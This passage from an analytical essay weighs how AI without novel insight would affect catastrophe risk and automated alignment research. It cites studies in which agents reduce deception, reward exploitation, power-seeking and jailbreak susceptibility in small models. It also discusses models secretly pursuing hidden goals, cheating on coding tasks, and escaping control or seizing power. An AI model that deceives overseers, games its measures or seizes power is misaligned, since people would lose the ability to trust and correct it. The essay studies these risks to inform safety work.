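| 100% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 0% | 10% |

A delay in AI's ability to produce novel insights reduces the risk only to the extent that people use the time well. Suppose AI is already powerful in 2030 but has no novel insights until 2036. A weapon that it would have invented in 2031 might then appear in 2037. If people did nothing useful in those six years, the danger would be the same as without the delay and s would be zero. If they built defences, agreed on limits or learned to control AI, s would be higher.

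Delay can also increase the risk from known means, because people live with powerful but unsafe AI for longer. If the 4% builds up evenly over a dangerous period of 10 years, and a lack of insight extends that period to 15 years, the risk from known means rises to about 6%. Even if AI lacked insight the whole time, the combined estimate would then be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 6% = 8.8%, instead of 8.2%.

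Risk estimates with an end date can make a delayed catastrophe look like a prevented one. Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes before 2070. If AI's lack of novel insight delayed a catastrophe from 2060 to 2080, his estimate would fall, even though the eventual risk would be no lower.

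## What missing insight would do to safety research

If a lack of insight delays dangerous AI, people will have uninventive AI to help them prepare, but that AI might be much better at making other AI powerful than at making it safe. The lack of insight could then increase the risk of catastrophe even while slowing AI progress.

Most of the safety work in question is alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Capability research aims to make AI better at its tasks. The argument for an imbalance between them goes like this:

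1. Researchers can improve AI's capabilities by trial and error against measured scores.
2. To make very capable AI safe, they need conceptual advances that are hard to check.
3. AI without insight therefore speeds up capability research more than alignment research.

There is decent evidence for the first premise, at least for the next few years. Claude Fable 5, for example, got most of the way to the human record in the nanoGPT speedrun without a fundamentally new method. But if capability research eventually needs another idea as important as the Transformer, a lack of insight will slow that research too. The second premise is much more disputed.

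### Research that is easy or hard to evaluate

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, testable predictions or proofs | Testing whether auditors can find a goal hidden in a model |
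| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Judging whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

People have a good record of judging experiments and proofs, but a poor one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for decades. Carlsmith therefore worries most about automating conceptual alignment research, where developers might not be able to tell whether AI was doing good work.

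Conceptual research in this sense differs from novel insight. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, although it was a huge conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test it. Conversely, judging whether a dozen experiments show that a model is safe might require no new concept, but the answer would be hard to check.

The size of the imbalance therefore depends on which version of the no-insight hypothesis is true. If AI has no insights at all, capability research also has to wait for people to have the next big idea. The imbalance is worst if AI has insights only where a computer can check them. Capability research would then get new ideas as well as faster execution, while conceptual safety work would get little of either.

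Carlsmith thinks that if AI massively accelerates capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans, the result is probably a "recipe for disaster" unless little safety work is needed. But he gives several reasons for hope. Much alignment research is already experimental, and its experiments often need less computing power than those in capability research. Companies also have a strong financial reason to fix bad evaluation, because it holds back capability research too, for example when a model cheats on a coding task.

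He also thinks that automated experiments could improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether listening to two AI systems debate the argument helps those people spot the mistakes. AI without insight could run thousands of these tests, though people might have to come up with the methods to try.

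A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay thinks capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment, because companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue or global chip production, while people have to evaluate alignment with their own faulty judgement.

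### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case for the second premise in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that tasks without clear criteria for success are more common in alignment than in capability research. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful AI.

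Combining the results is also hard, because they may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But even if no paper contains a careless mistake, there may be a 10% chance that all ten depend on a false assumption and so provide no evidence. In that case, the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals falls only to about 5%.

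Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make these problems worse. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the remaining errors, just as experiments led physicists to abandon the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. In alignment, developers might discover an error only after they had deployed a dangerous model.

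Even an AI with novel insights about alignment could make the same mistakes, and people might find its arguments even harder to follow. So if Bowkis and colleagues are right, insight alone would not make AI useful for the hardest safety work.

### When the helper is already dangerous

Yudkowsky argues that AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, so people couldn't trust its solution. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky compares such systems to "aliens who are possibly lying". He points out that people couldn't even settle his long disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano about alignment, although both were honest humans.

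Yudkowsky thinks that solving the safety problem takes insight, and that an AI with enough of it would be too dangerous to ask for help. He would therefore expect little benefit from waiting for inventive AI to do safety research. A lack of insight would at least delay the dangerous systems.

Carlsmith disagrees because he wants AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not superintelligence. He thinks the first such systems may have no secret plans of their own, and he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build them mostly with experimental work like today's. Making superintelligence safe would still take a lot of conceptual research, but these systems could help with it.

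He also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at that level. Help should then be available no later than the danger. This may not be true if AI lacks insight, because an AI could seize power with existing technology and still be unable to produce the ideas that alignment needs. The danger would then come before the help, which is a stronger reason for concern than slow safety research alone.

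### The case for experiments

Many researchers think most progress on safety can come from experiments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, was optimistic partly because of the "empirical low-hanging fruit" still available. But in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected this to get people only "part of the way" and said that existing techniques would not work on superhuman AI.

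AI has since started to do some of this experimental work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. It had agents study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, and Anthropic concluded that automating "this kind of research is already practical".

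In the largest test so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

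The agents could not use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Its score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. This was averaged over three to five tests in a way that rewarded improving all of them.

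| Failure | Gap closed by the best AI method | Human ideas | Hours for AI to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Revealing private information | 57% | None | – |
| Seeking power | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
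| Making unsupported claims | 40% | None | – |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | None | – |
| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

All ten problems became less severe, though the table shows that most were far from solved. For every problem, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems they tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the best AI method was selected from about 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

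Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a more dramatic difference, with AI closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%. The 20% appears to be an average over human ideas, since the paper also shows two scores for individual human ideas on deception, 51% and 68%. A company that wanted to use human ideas would pick the best one, so the average makes people look worse than they are.

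### What the agents didn't need to invent

The study is good evidence that AI can do useful safety work without novel insight. On the problem of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods used a technique from one existing line of research. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results on average, and the agents did worse in a single run without the literature review. They seem to have succeeded mostly by choosing known methods and tuning them.

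Chen and colleagues had two more agents use only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel. These methods scored at least as well on the main tests. In an open-ended audit, where a model tests the trained system in simulated conversations, the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing agreement with false beliefs. Novelty sometimes helped, but the agents could improve every score without aiming for it.

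The agents could also work on a slightly more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten problems. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

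In every case, people had already identified the problem and worked out how to measure it. The agents did not discover a new way for AI to be dangerous or show that a low score on these tests would mean a superhuman system was safe. The study doesn't test these conceptual parts of the work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

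They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if AI had plenty of good ideas. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so testing each fix would take much longer than half an hour.

### When extra time outweighs the imbalance

A slower takeoff gives people more time, which Yudkowsky considers valuable in principle. In an essay published by MIRI, he says that alignment would not be impossible if people had 100 years and unlimited retries. He says they lack simple ideas that work, and he gives an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a smooth curve called a sigmoid to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds, until researchers adopted a simpler function that worked much better. A few extra years might yield some ideas like that, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to find enough of them in time.

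Whether a delay helps depends on how much safety research people finish before AI becomes dangerous. Let C be the number of years of capability research still to do at today's pace, a the factor by which AI speeds up that research, and b the factor by which it speeds up safety research. Then:

years until dangerous AI = C / a

safety research done by then = C × b / a

A lack of insight increases the amount of safety research people complete only if it slows capability research by a larger factor than safety research. If it slows both by the same factor, people get more years but complete the same amount.

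Suppose C is 10 years, and making AI safe takes conceptual work that would need three years at today's pace:

| Type of AI | a | b, for conceptual work | Years until dangerous AI | Conceptual work done, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive, and people can use its safety ideas | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Inventive, but people can't tell which safety ideas are right | 10 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
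| No insight, capability research only slightly slower | 8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| No insight, capability research much slower | 3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4 |

These numbers are invented, but they show when the imbalance matters. A lack of insight does the most harm if inventive AI would have produced safety ideas that people could recognise as correct, and if capability research needs little insight. If people couldn't have used the AI's ideas anyway, as Yudkowsky and perhaps Bowkis and colleagues would expect, they lose almost nothing without them, and any delay helps. A delay also helps if experiments are enough to make AI safe, because AI without insight can still run those quickly.

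Some safety measures, such as passing laws and negotiating agreements, depend on time rather than research, and AI can't speed them up very much. If AI lacked insight, governments would have more time for these measures, even if safety research slowed as much as capability research.

Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable, especially in a fast takeoff, but warns that companies may not put enough staff, money and computing power into safety. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make developers complacent. A company whose agents had fixed every problem it could measure might easily decide it no longer needed to slow down.

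### How much this could change risk estimates

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of takeover risk has no separate premise about how much AI will speed up safety research. Both the imbalance and the delay could affect the 40% he assigns to his premise about the difficulty of building safe AI, but a reader can't tell how much he allowed for either. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked for overall probabilities, so participants may have considered both without estimating them separately.

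In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk from alignment failure at about 10% and guessed that doing some of the necessary work really well might cut it to 5%. His definition of alignment was narrow and left out most of what people usually worry about with AI.

Suppose his figures applied to the example above, and the risk fell in proportion to the share of the three years of conceptual work that people finished. With inventive AI whose ideas people could use, the risk would be 5%. It would rise to 7.5% if AI had no insight and capability research slowed only slightly. But if people couldn't identify the right ideas, the risk would be 8% with inventive AI, and would fall to 5% if AI had no insight and capability research slowed greatly as a result.
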